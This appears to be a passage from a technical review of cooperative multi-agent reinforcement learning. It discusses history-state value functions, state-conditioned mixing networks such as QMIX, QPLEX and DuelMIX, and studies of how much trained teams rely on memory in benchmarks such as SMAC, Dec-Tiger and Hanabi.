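$$Q^\pi(\tau, s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s', o'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, O(o' \mid a, s') \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid \tau')\, Q^\pi(\tau', s', a'), \qquad \tau' = (\tau, a, o').$$

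A state alone has no single value, because it doesn't determine what agents with memories will do next. Here $\tau$ determines how the agents behave and $s$ determines how the environment behaves, so nothing is missing. Averaging over the states that are possible given $\tau$ returns the ordinary joint value:

$$Q^\pi(\tau, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau)\, Q^\pi(\tau, s, a).$$

The agents choose $a$ without seeing $s$, so their choice adds no information about the state, and the correct weights are the belief. Baisero and Amato proved this for a single agent, and Lyu and colleagues proved it for teams.

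The pair of policies that Lyu and colleagues analysed in Dec-Tiger shows the difference. Each agent listens twice and then opens the door that its own sounds favour, and the state-based value of listening is −18.175 everywhere. These are the history-state values of listening once more:

| What the agents have heard | Tiger left | Tiger right | Probability of left | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
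| Nothing yet | −16.175 | −16.175 | 0.5 | −16.175 |
| Both heard left, then both heard right | −14.175 | −14.175 | 0.5 | −14.175 |
| One heard left twice, the other right twice | −102 | −102 | 0.5 | −102 |
| Both heard left twice | 18 | −52 | 0.999 | 17.93 |

The averages match the true values after every one of these histories.

Adding the state can also make the values easier to learn. If both agents have heard left once and open the right door together, they earn 20 or −50, with an average of 17.89 and a standard deviation of about 12. If the learner also knows the state, the reward for this joint action is fixed. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that, on average, extra information about the state can only lower the variance of the return that the network has to predict.

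### The danger in the maximum

The history-state value above assumes fixed policies. Q-learning instead takes a maximum over next actions, and this is where the state does damage. Suppose the learner maximises separately for each state:

$$Q(\tau, s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(\tau', s', a')\right].$$

The ordinary state-based $Q^*(s, a)$ solves this equation for every $\tau$, so adding the history does not change the learned values, which are again those of a team that can see the tiger.

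The correct order is to average over states first and maximise afterwards. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate IGM accordingly:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid \tau)\, Q(\tau, s, a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(\tau_n, a_n)\Big).$$

A learner usually can't compute this average, because it doesn't know the belief and each replayed step contains only one state. But if the same joint action is best in every state, the order of averaging over states and maximising over actions doesn't matter.

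### How QMIX uses the state

*QMIX* feeds the state to small extra networks, called hypernetworks, whose outputs are the weights of the mixing network. For each layer of the mixing network, one hypernetwork applies a linear layer to $s$ and takes absolute values, so that no weight is negative. Others produce the biases. The joint value is therefore

$$Q(\tau, s, a) = f_s\big(Q_1(\tau_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(\tau_n, a_n)\big),$$

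with a different function $f_s$ for each state. The state could have been another input to the mixing network itself, but the non-negative weights would then have forced the joint value to rise with every number in $s$. Through the hypernetworks, it can depend on $s$ in any way.

Each agent picks its action from its own $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ and never receives the state. The mixing network and hypernetworks are no longer needed after training.

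Marchesini and colleagues prove that using the state cannot make the joint choice disagree with the agents' local choices. For any fixed $s$, $f_s$ never decreases when a local value increases, so the agents' separate best actions give the highest joint value. The local values don't depend on $s$, so the same joint action is best in every state, and therefore under any average over states, including the one weighted by the belief.

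### A limit of the monotone form

This proof shows that local and joint choices agree, but not that training produces the right local values. For example, in Dec-Tiger, suppose Agent 2 always listens. Agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice and has one step remaining before a time limit. For this history, Agent 1's only actions in the buffer are listening and opening the right door, which appear equally often.

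| | Tiger left | Tiger right | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.970 | 0.030 | |
| Reward for opening right | 9 | −101 | 5.68 |
| Reward for listening | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Best QMIX fit for opening right | 3.5 | −101 | 0.34 |
| Best QMIX fit for listening | 3.5 | −2 | 3.33 |

Opening the door is better on average, but listening is better when the tiger is on the right, and $f_s$ can't reverse agent 1's ranking of the two actions in only one state. If agent 1 ranks opening first, the best fit in the tiger-right state is −51.5 for both actions, and the belief-weighted squared error is 148. If it ranks listening first, the best fit in the tiger-left state is 3.5 for both, and the error is 59. The learner therefore settles on listening, which gives a reward of −2, although opening has an expected reward of 5.68.

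A mixing network without the state would fit the two averages exactly and lead to the correct action. A local Q-function trained directly towards history-state values would do the same, because a network that doesn't take $s$ as input has the smallest squared error at the average over states. QMIX instead compares values state by state, which lets a rare but large loss outweigh a frequent small gain. The result also depends on the data, since opening the right door would rank slightly higher if the buffer contained opening the left door just as often.

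*QMIX* acknowledges that an agent in a Dec-POMDP may be unable to tell which state it is in, and that the mixing network can't represent the true state's values if the agent ranks its actions wrongly for that state.

### QPLEX, weighted QMIX and DuelMIX

The theory behind QPLEX uses joint histories, but the implementations that Marchesini and colleagues examined use the state in their place. With $V_i$ for the value of an agent's best action and $A_i$ for its advantages, the implemented form is

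$$Q(\tau, s, a) = \sum_i \big[w_i(s)\, V_i(\tau_i) + b_i(s)\big] + \sum_i \lambda_i(s, a)\, w_i(s)\, A_i(\tau_i, a_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are positive. The state still can't change which joint action is best, and Marchesini and colleagues extend their proof to this case.

But QPLEX no longer covers every function that satisfies IGM. Within one state, the value of the agents' own choices is now a sum with one term per agent. Suppose the tiger in Dec-Tiger is on the left, and each agent listens once and then opens the door opposite the sound. The agents earn 20 if both heard left, −50 if both heard right, and −100 if they heard different sides. If these values were a sum with one term per agent, the two matching cases would have the same total as the two mixed cases, but the totals are −30 and −200. QPLEX could represent all four values if $b_i$ could depend on the joint history,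 as in the original theory.

No such proof exists for weighted QMIX. Its original analysis assumes that the agents see the full state, and Marchesini and colleagues found that their proof method doesn't carry over to it. Weighted QMIX also trains a central Q-function without the monotone restriction, so nothing in its structure prevents the state from changing that function's best action. How much harm this does in practice is a separate question.

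*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces QFIX, which uses an additional network to correct a simple factorised function with a positive weight and an offset. QFIX has the same gap as QPLEX if this network receives only the state. If the network also receives the joint history, QFIX can represent every function that IGM allows, and taking any average over states does not change its best joint action.

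Marchesini and colleagues propose a different fix, DuelMIX. Each agent's network outputs $V_i$ and $A_i$ separately, whereas QPLEX derives both from a single $Q_i$. The joint value of the best actions is a weighted sum of the $V_i$. The weights depend on the state and on all the agents' values, and they can be positive or negative. This is safe because the sum doesn't affect which actions the agents choose.

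The DuelMIX paper states that DuelMIX can represent every function that satisfies IGM, but its proof does not establish this. The proof sets $b_i(s)$ and $\lambda_i(s, a)$ to values that depend on the agents' histories, but neither term takes the histories as input. For a given state and joint action, DuelMIX's advantage part is still a sum of one term per agent.

### Tests with and without the state

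Marchesini and colleagues first compared the methods on Box Pushing, with two agents on a 30×30 grid. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The team earns 100 for pushing a large box to the goal, which requires both agents, and 10 for a small box, which requires one. The team loses 10 if an agent hits the boundary or pushes the large box alone. The episode ends when any box reaches the goal, or after 100 steps.

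With the earlier methods, both agents wandered until one pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, both agents learned to go straight to the small boxes and push them at the same time, which is better, but they still ignored the large box. All the methods in this comparison used the state, so the comparison tests DuelMIX's structure and not the value of the extra input.

The second set of tests used SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft battles, with ten runs per method. A return of 20 means the team defeats every enemy. DuelMIX had the highest average return on most of the seven maps. On three SMACLite maps, Marchesini and colleagues then replaced the state with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with a vector of zeros. With zeros, the mixing network has the same weights in every situation.

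| Method | Mixer's input | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 5 Stalkers and 10 Zealots per side | 7 Stalkers and 7 Zealots per side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QMIX | State | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| QMIX | Random | 12.4 | 9.2 | 12.7 |
| QMIX | Zeros | 11.4 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| QPLEX | State | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| QPLEX | Random | 13.9 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| QPLEX | Zeros | 14.4 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
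| DuelMIX | State | 18.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| DuelMIX | Random | 17.2 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| DuelMIX | Zeros | 17.0 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

QMIX loses between 3.6 and 7.8 points without the state. DuelMIX loses at most 1.6, and on the middle map it loses nothing.

However, Marchesini and colleagues had chosen the training settings for the versions with the state. When they tuned the other versions on the middle map, QMIX reached 14.5 with random numbers and 14.7 with zeros, against 15.8 with the state. Most of its apparent loss on that map therefore came from the settings. QPLEX reached 18.0 with random numbers and 18.3 with zeros, against 16.2 with the state, although its results with the state varied by about 2 points between runs. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that noise in the mixing weights may help by increasing exploration, but this can't explain the result with zeros, which add no noise.

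The state mattered more in an older ablation, from the 2018 QMIX paper. It removed the hypernetworks, so the mixing weights no longer depended on the state. On two maps with mixed unit types, this version did no better or only slightly better than VDN, while the full QMIX did well. Adding a state-dependent term to VDN's sum was not enough either. The resulting agents never learned to keep their Stalkers away from the enemy's Zealots, as QMIX's agents did.

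Both sets of results are compatible with the state helping the mixing network fit values. They also suggest that the benefit depends on the method and its settings. The tuned comparison covers only one map, and Marchesini and colleagues ran the replacement experiments only on the StarCraft-like maps. Box Pushing would have been a harder test because the agents see far less.

### Critics that see the state

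In actor-critic methods, the critic isn't used to choose actions, so it can receive the state without any monotone restriction. However, Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic that receives only the state can give a biased policy gradient, even if it has learned its values perfectly. A critic that receives both the joint history and the state gives the correct gradient on average.

The drawback of a history-state critic is more variance. In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a barista doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Given the barista's history, serving tea has an expected value of exactly 0. A history-state critic gives it a value of 1 for customers who want tea and −1 for those who want coffee, and these values average out only over many policy updates. In experiments, Lyu and colleagues still found history-state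 critics preferable overall, because they are easier to train accurately.

The clearest comparison comes from single agents. Baisero and Amato trained three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs for each setting:

- The state-only critic was competitive on one task. On the others it failed, settled on a poor policy, or in one case collapsed after learning.
- The history critic did well on some tasks and failed on others, where learning a useful summary of the history was too hard.
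- The history-state critic was among the best on every task. On two tasks where the agent must visit a priest to find out which way heaven lies, it was the only one that learned.

Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps because it is a noisy hint about the belief $P(s \mid \tau)$, which the critic would otherwise have to work out from the history. They doubt that the true state itself matters, since in theory any state drawn at random from the belief would give the same bias and variance. Their argument doesn't extend to the random vectors in the SMACLite tests, because those carry no information about the history.

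Lambrechts and colleagues explain the benefit more formally. When a critic receives only a compressed summary of the history, aliasing adds error terms to their convergence bound. These terms disappear when the critic also receives the state.

A critic may not need its own recurrent network. Louette and colleagues gave the critic the state $s$ and the policy's hidden vector $z$, and proved that this is as good as giving it the state and the full history. The policy acts only on $z$, so $z$ determines how the agent will respond to future observations, and $s$ determines how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The proof fails without the state because two histories with the same $z$ can lead to different beliefs about the state.

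In Louette and colleagues' drone chase, the pursuer had ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of its target. Over 20 runs, the new critic learned faster than one with its own recurrent network and performed at least as well by the end. It matched a state-only critic in an open arena and did only marginally better in one with a wall. The target followed one of four scripted behaviours, and they note that the method doesn't directly apply if the target is also a learning agent with a memory. In a team, the critic would need every agent's hidden vector, since each one affects what happens next.

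The critic does not need the whole state either. Ebi and colleagues prove that any signal that depends on the state keeps the gradient unbiased, provided the critic also sees the history. On 12 single-agent tasks, partial signals often matched or beat the full state, although Ebi and colleagues reported only the best signal they tried for six of the tasks. In a card-matching game, the critic with the full state struggled, probably because much of it was irrelevant.

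They tested this explanation in an artificial task with 20 states, each described by five numbers. The agent saw the first two numbers, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. The table shows the total return over training, averaged over ten runs.

| Extra input to the critic | Total return |
| --- | --- |
| None | 106,000 |
| Numbers 1, 2 and 3 | 108,000 |
| Numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123,000 |
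| All five | 119,000 |

The runs varied by about 17,000, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Irrelevant inputs might also explain why QPLEX did better with zeros as input than with the full state of a 30-unit battle, but Marchesini and colleagues did not test mixing networks that receive only part of the state.

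## How much trained teams depend on memory

In the worst case, a reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses histories, but the benchmarks researchers use to train teams may be easier. A simple test is to train the same team twice, once with a recurrent network and once with a feed-forward network that receives only the latest observation, and compare the returns.

### Thirty-seven tasks with and without memory

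Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared recurrent and feed-forward teams on 37 tasks. They trained agents without shared weights, using MAPPO and independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic receives only local information. They tuned the training settings separately for every task and ran ten random seeds per set-up. For each pair of runs with the same task, algorithm and seed, they subtracted the feed-forward team's return from the recurrent team's.

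They tested whether the differences were reliable with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For example, if five pairs give differences of 6, 3, −1, 4 and 2, the −1 has rank 1 and the positive ranks sum to 14 out of a possible 15. If each sign were a coin toss, 2 of the 32 sign patterns would give 14 or more, a probability of 0.0625, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the −1 were +1, the probability would be 1/32, which is significant. The test therefore depends more on how consistently memory helps than on how much it helps.

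Memory gave a significant gain in 16 of the 37 tasks (43%). The table also shows how many tasks passed three further tests, explained below.

| Suite | Tasks | Memory raises the return | Teammate's information predicts actions | Actions coupled within a step | Influence across steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
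| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots with several controllers) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The 43% combines 15 particle and SMAX tasks, all of which benefited from memory, with 22 other tasks, only one of which did. About one of those 22 tests would pass by chance at a threshold of 0.05. The five original Overcooked layouts are fully observable, so a reactive policy is enough there by construction. Excluding them raises the share to 50% (16 of 32).

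In the particle environments, simple agents move around a plane with landmarks. The last column shows how strongly the agents' actions depended on their histories, using a measure defined in the next part.

| Task | What an agent lacks | Median gain from memory | History–action measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Reference | Its own goal, which its partner sees and can send through a 10-number channel | 6.50 | about 0.06 |
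| Speaker–Listener | The goal, which a stationary speaker sends through a 3-number channel | 14.84 | about 0.10 |
| Simple Spread | Which landmark each teammate will cover, with no channel | 2.50 | highest of the three |

The gains are in each task's own reward units, so their sizes are not directly comparable. All three are significant, including the gain in Simple Reference, where Tessera and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as close to reactive.

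### Actions that depend on history without any gain

Higher returns show that memory is useful. To find out whether a policy uses its history at all, Tessera and colleagues measured how much the history says about the agent's action once the current observation is known. With $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss, their history–action relevance (HAR) for a recurrent agent is

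$$\text{HAR} = \mathcal{H}(a_i \mid o_i) - \mathcal{H}(a_i \mid o_i, z_i), \qquad \text{HAR}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{HAR}}{\mathcal{H}(a_i \mid o_i)}.$$

The normalised version runs from 0 to 1. For feed-forward agents, a window of past observations takes the place of the hidden vector $z_i$.

In Dec-Tiger, an agent might open a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. After a left sound, it opens the right door 37% of the time and listens again 63% of the time, so its latest observation leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about its action. Its running count of the sounds removes all of that uncertainty, so the normalised value is 1. But a high value doesn't prove that memory is useful. An agent with two equally good actions that keeps repeating whichever it chose first would also score close to 1, even though forgetting that choice wouldn't reduce its reward.

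Tessera and colleagues compared the measure with a baseline, which they obtained by shuffling each agent's actions within every episode, and the measure exceeded it in all 37 tasks. They concluded that trained policies always depend on history to some degree, although in more than half the tasks this dependence brought no measurable gain. The test was lenient, however, because they took the highest value over agents and training set-ups and required it only to exceed the baseline's average.

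The table's other columns come from related measures. One tests whether a teammate's past and present observations help predict an agent's action beyond the agent's own history. Twenty-six tasks passed, but the result is hard to interpret. Each agent acts only on its own history, so a teammate's history adds nothing once the agent's own history is fully known, and the exact value is 0. Positive estimates must come from an incomplete record of the history or from errors in the estimator. They may still reflect something real, because the share of Overcooked layouts that passed rose from 1 of 5 in the first version to 9 of 11 in the second, which hid information from teammates.

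The remaining two measures concern coordination. Coupling within a step means two agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain, as when the agents have settled into fixed roles. Influence across steps means one agent's past helps predict another's present action, even after accounting for the other's own past.

Hanabi is the clearest case in which teams depend on history without gaining from it. Recurrent teams scored only 0.279 points more out of 25 than non-recurrent teams, which was not significant, although memory should matter in a game where players see their partners' cards but not their own and must work out their hands from clues. Tessera and colleagues (2026) attribute this to PPO's failure to exploit the recurrent network. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from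 nearly equal scores that the game doesn't test memory. It also noted that the agents' observations contained the whole discard pile, which a human player might have to remember.

The Q-learning result of Gallici and colleagues fits the earlier reading better. Their agents reached about 24 points without a recurrent network, so memory could add only about one more point, at least for partners who trained together.

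The 2025 study also shows that how much a team's actions depend on memory is a poor guide to how much memory helps. The information that hidden vectors carried about actions was 33% of its theoretical maximum on a randomised SMAX map and 32% in Hanabi, but memory improved returns by a large margin on the SMAX map and hardly at all in Hanabi.

### Playing without looking

If the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, a team can play optimally without observations by following one fixed sequence of joint actions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *SMACv2* to examine the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle maps used in much of the work on QMIX and its successors. They trained "open-loop" agents that received only the time step and their own label, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations.

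With MAPPO, the open-loop agents did as well as the others on several maps, including the one with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots per side. On other maps, such as 8 Marines against 9, they did much worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop QMIX agents on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved, and these did well on some maps where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. Both methods failed on only four maps. The agents still had some information about the game, because they received the list of available actions, which shows when an enemy is in range.

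Ellis and colleagues also tested how much QMIX's joint values depend on what the agents see. They trained a new network to predict the Q-values of a trained QMIX team from inputs in which every observation and state feature was set to zero. Its error peaked at about 15% of the average Q-value and was 5 to 10% for most of an episode. These errors are small, but the choice of action can depend on even smaller differences. In the Dec-Tiger calculation for a central controller, opening the door was worth 17.89 and listening 17.20, a gap of 4%.

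On SMACv2, a replacement for the SMAC benchmark that randomises units and starting positions, open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any map. Hiding all the features added an error of at least 12% of the average Q-value, compared with at most 7% on the original SMAC maps.

These results show that agents need observations in SMACv2, but not that they need memory. When Ellis and colleagues removed recurrence from MAPPO on the five-unit maps, performance fell significantly, most of all with Zerg units, but the feed-forward agents still learned reasonable policies. With fixed starting positions, the recurrent agents won close to 100% of battles. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was coping with many different battles, more than inferring what an agent could not see.

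A team can also avoid the need for memory by agreeing on a convention during training. In the 2025 study, Tessera and colleagues built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. The shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions, and each agent observes only what its two neighbours did at the previous step. If all the agents settle on a fixed pattern of actions, each can predict the others without observing anything, although the game appears to demand careful modelling of partners. The table gives the scores of agents trained with IPPO, including "blind" ones that received no observations, and the scores after agents with fixed rules replaced two of the four.

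| Agents | Four that trained together | Two replaced by fixed partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The drop in the last column shows that the conventions are brittle, but it doesn't show that the agents failed at their task. Agents in a Dec-POMDP team train and act with the same partners, so conventions are a good solution for them.

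The same networks learned to use memory when conventions could not work. Tessera and colleagues trained two agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners, each of which cycled through actions, repeating each one for a few steps. Every episode started at a random point in these cycles. The recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed.

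### Two explanations for a missing gain

When a recurrent team does no better than a feed-forward one, the task may not need memory, or the network may not have learned to use it. The 37-task audit shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. A GRU can represent a reactive policy, because its gates can discard the old hidden vector, so with perfect training the gap (recurrent return minus feed-forward return) could never be negative. Yet the recurrent teams earned 220 less than the feed-forward teams on one fully observable Overcooked layout and 1,028 less on a four-legged robot in MaBrax. The gap is therefore the benefit of memory minus the return lost because the recurrent network is harder to train. In the second version of Overcooked, where nine of the eleven gaps were negative, this lost return could hide a benefit from memory.

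The audit also trained only PPO agents, and Tessera and colleagues warn that other algorithms might give different results. Unlike PPO, Q-learners replay old experience. Foerster and colleagues found that a recurrent Q-learner can partly tell how old an episode is, so an independent Q-learner could gain from recurrence even on a task that needs no memory. They also suspected that whole histories are harder to overfit than single observations because they are more varied. Neither effect involves the hidden state of the environment.

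Direct tests on value-based teams are rarer, and their results are mixed. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, reports that removing the recurrent layer made no important difference on a map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots per side, which open-loop agents can also win. Recurrence was crucial on a map where 3 Stalkers face 5 Zealots and have to keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps.

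*UPDeT* (2021) replaces the usual GRU agent with a transformer that reads the units an agent can see, together with a hidden vector from the previous step. The paper tested this network on SMAC with VDN, QMIX and a third factorisation method. Performance fell significantly without the hidden vector.

The audit's results on the two Stalker maps are the opposite of QMIX's. In SMAX, the median gain from memory was 1.169 with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots per side, the second largest of the nine original maps, and only 0.228 with 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots. Several differences could contribute to this disagreement, since SMAX is a separate implementation of the battles and the audit used PPO agents with their own weights. It is still a reason not to assume that a map that requires memory for one learner will require it for another.

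### Counting memory values with a planner

The planner of Sinha and colleagues (2026) limits each agent to a fixed number of memory values. It avoids much of this ambiguity because it doesn't have to train a recurrent network. An agent with only one value can remember nothing, though its policy may still depend on the time step. The table gives the returns on the original Dec-Tiger.

| Task | Steps | 1 value | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values |
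| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 |
| Box Pushing | 50 | 1,112.67 | 1,192.46 | 1,200.06 | 1,204.52 |
| Box Pushing | 100 | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 |
| Mars Rovers | 50 | 126.43 | 126.34 | 127.24 | not run |
| Mars Rovers | 100 | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | not run |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the Mars Rovers figures in the one-value column appear as results for two values. The columns are so close that this changes little.)

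In Dec-Tiger, a single extra memory value turns a large loss into a large gain. In Box Pushing over 100 steps, going from one value to four raises the return by about 9%, and in Mars Rovers the differences are below 1%. Returns sometimes fall slightly as memory grows, because the planner stops at a policy that no agent can improve alone, and that policy may not be the best one.

Over 50 steps, leading planners that use histories reach 81.03 in Dec-Tiger, 1,209.80 in Box Pushing and 128.95 in Mars Rovers. The agents without memory get 92% of the best known return in Box Pushing and 98% in Mars Rovers. Dec-Tiger depends more on memory, although it has only two states and is by far the smallest of the three, so the size of a task is a poor guide to how much memory it needs.

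In the Box Pushing task, a small grid with two agents, each agent's learned policy responds to what is directly in front of it. The agent moves forward if the cell is empty, turns when it sees its partner, and pushes when it sees the large box. The task then resets. In Mars Rovers, each rover sees its own position and whether anyone has already carried out an experiment there, so it doesn't need to remember which sites the team has finished.

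### What makes a task need memory

A task requires memory only if its episodes differ in ways the agents cannot know in advance. Otherwise, knowing the current time step is enough, as on many SMAC maps. Even when episodes vary randomly, agents may not need memory, because the current observation may reveal everything that matters. In MaBrax's robot tasks, for example, an agent senses the angles and speeds of its own and its neighbours' joints, which Tessera and colleagues think is enough to choose the next movement.

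An agent needs memory when its latest observation lacks information it must act on. A clue may appear only once, as in the T-shaped maze, or each observation may be too noisy to act on alone, as in Dec-Tiger. In both cases, memory is needed only if the agent cannot see a record of the past, such as the one in the Mars Rovers observations or Hanabi's discard pile. A designer can therefore change how much memory a task needs by changing what the agents observe, without changing its states, actions or rewards.

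Teammates can also create uncertainty, but only if their behaviour varies in ways that joint training doesn't make predictable. Random starting points in the partners' cycles created this uncertainty in the prediction game.

Ellis and colleagues set a stricter condition, calling partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that matters for another agent's choices and that the other agent cannot see or infer from its own observation. They built this into a harder version of SMACv2 in which six units fight five. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. A random draw decides, with probability $p$, whether each teammate can see that enemy too, and the result stays fixed for as long as the first agent survives. They also removed the list of available actions, since it would reveal which enemies are in range.

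With $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases. With $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p = 0.5$ was hardly better. The gap was generally smaller for QMIX. Memory alone cannot close the gap, because an agent cannot remember an enemy it has never seen. It would have to infer the enemy's position from how its teammates move and whom they attack, and remembering their past behaviour could help. Ellis and colleagues did not report results for memoryless agents on this version, so how much recurrence contributes there is unknown.
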